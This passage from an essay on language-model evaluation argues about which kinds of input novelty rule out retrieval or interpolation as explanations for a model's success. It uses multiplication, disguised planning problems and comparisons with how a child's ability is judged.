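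Closer examples would shrink the error but usually not remove it. If a corpus contained 10 million products of five-digit numbers, spread evenly over the range, the nearest stored pair would typically be about 14 units from a new one. The stored product would differ from the correct one by several hundred thousand, or roughly 0.02% of a typical product. A system that copied it would tend to get the first few digits right and most of the others wrong. A model that gets every digit right on 1,000 random products must therefore be doing something other than copying the nearest stored answer.

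Blending can give exact products in special cases. For example, the average of 12,000 × 31,000 and 14,000 × 31,000 is exactly 13,000 × 31,000, because the two stored products share a factor. With 10 million stored products, each number would be the second factor in about 110 of them, so the system would often have suitable examples. But it would have to find examples with the right factor, calculate the correct weights and multiply long numbers by those weights. A system that could do this would already contain a good deal of arithmetic.

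Tasks that require an exact answer, such as multiplication or addition in base 9, are therefore better evidence than tasks with partial credit, such as translating nonsense words, where a nearly correct blend can score well.

### What each kind of novelty excludes

Success on a new input counts against different explanations depending on what is new about it.

| What is new | Explanation that success excludes | Explanation that remains |
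|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | Word-for-word recall of the question with its answer | Recall of the same content in other words |
| The position, outside the convex hull | Filling a gap between training points by averaging them | Using the closest blend or the closest example |
| The distance from every training example, by a measure fixed in advance | Copying or slightly adjusting a close example | Using a method learned from examples that look different |
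| The content, with no other version of the problem in the corpus | Recall of a finished solution | Applying known methods, helped by practice with similar tests |
| The combination of familiar parts | Recall of a single document that contains the whole combination | Retrieving the parts separately and joining them |
| The combination, outside Chang and colleagues' coverage | Swapping fragments that the training data show to be interchangeable | Using another learned regularity, or guessing |

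The last row gives the best evidence of internal structure, because a larger test can rule out lucky guesses. However, researchers can determine the coverage only in small experiments.

A test can rule out both explanations only if it rules them out for the same inputs. Suppose half the questions in a test have new wording but familiar content, while the other half have new content but ask for something that a close example answers well enough. Even after a high score, at least one of the explanations remains possible for every question. A better test would generate its problems from a defined range too large to store, require exact answers and include many similar problems with different solutions.

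Disguised planning problems with hundreds of blocks also provide evidence against retrieval. There are far too many possible problems to store in a list, and a checker rejects any plan with an illegal move. But the evidence is less direct than in the multiplication example, because nobody has measured how often a plan copied from the most similar training example would work.

### When the similarity measure does the work

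One reply to the retrieval view is that a similarity measure good enough for successful retrieval is itself internal structure. For example, a system that compares numbers by their last digit instead of their size needs only ten stored examples to classify every whole number as even or odd. It retrieves a stored answer each time, but its similarity measure contains the essential fact that only the last digit matters.

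Similarly, a language model whose embeddings place a disguised planning problem next to an ordinary one with the same solution has already done much of what is needed to solve the disguised problem. Evidence that a model answers by retrieval therefore does not by itself show that it lacks internal structure.

However, the reply can make the conclusion trivial. The rule that uses 1 and −1 also has a similarity measure, ordinary distance, and finding structure of that kind in a language model would not be impressive. To make the claim informative, its proponents have to specify which differences the model ignores and on which tasks ignoring them leads to correct answers. A measure that groups problems by their method of solution across many subjects would be much harder to distinguish from understanding than one that works only for even and odd numbers, which is a shortcut.

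Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of similarity measure a model uses. Chang and colleagues could say more about their small models because they also examined the internal representations. The argument from the number of inputs shows at most that a large model has some internal structure, and evidence like Chang and colleagues' would show what that structure is. Neither would refute Kambhampati's separate claim that a model can't guarantee its answers, because a system with an excellent similarity measure can still make mistakes and fail to notice them.

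### Finite samples of human ability

Another reply is that people's abilities are also known only from finite samples. Teachers accept that a child can multiply without asking the child to work out all 8.1 billion products. Block similarly argues that nobody could pass a Turing Test that lasted 500 years, so a definition of intelligence that required unlimited success would exclude everyone. The claim that people could continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died already relies on a theory of how their minds work.

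The reply shows that a finite sample is not an objection in itself. Twenty correct answers can convince a teacher that a child can multiply because she can dismiss most other explanations. No child has memorized billions of products, and a child who uses the written method usually leaves intermediate steps and makes recognizable mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If she learned that the child had seen the questions and answers the day before, the same twenty answers would prove very little.

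Developers train language models on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Some explanations for a high score that are far-fetched for a child can therefore be plausible for a model, so the same score can be stronger evidence that the child has learned a general method. This difference shrinks as a test rules out more of the other explanations. If a model without a calculator correctly multiplied 1,000 random pairs of ten-digit numbers, the amount of text it was trained on would hardly matter, because no corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of such products, and interpolating between the nearest ones would give the wrong digits.
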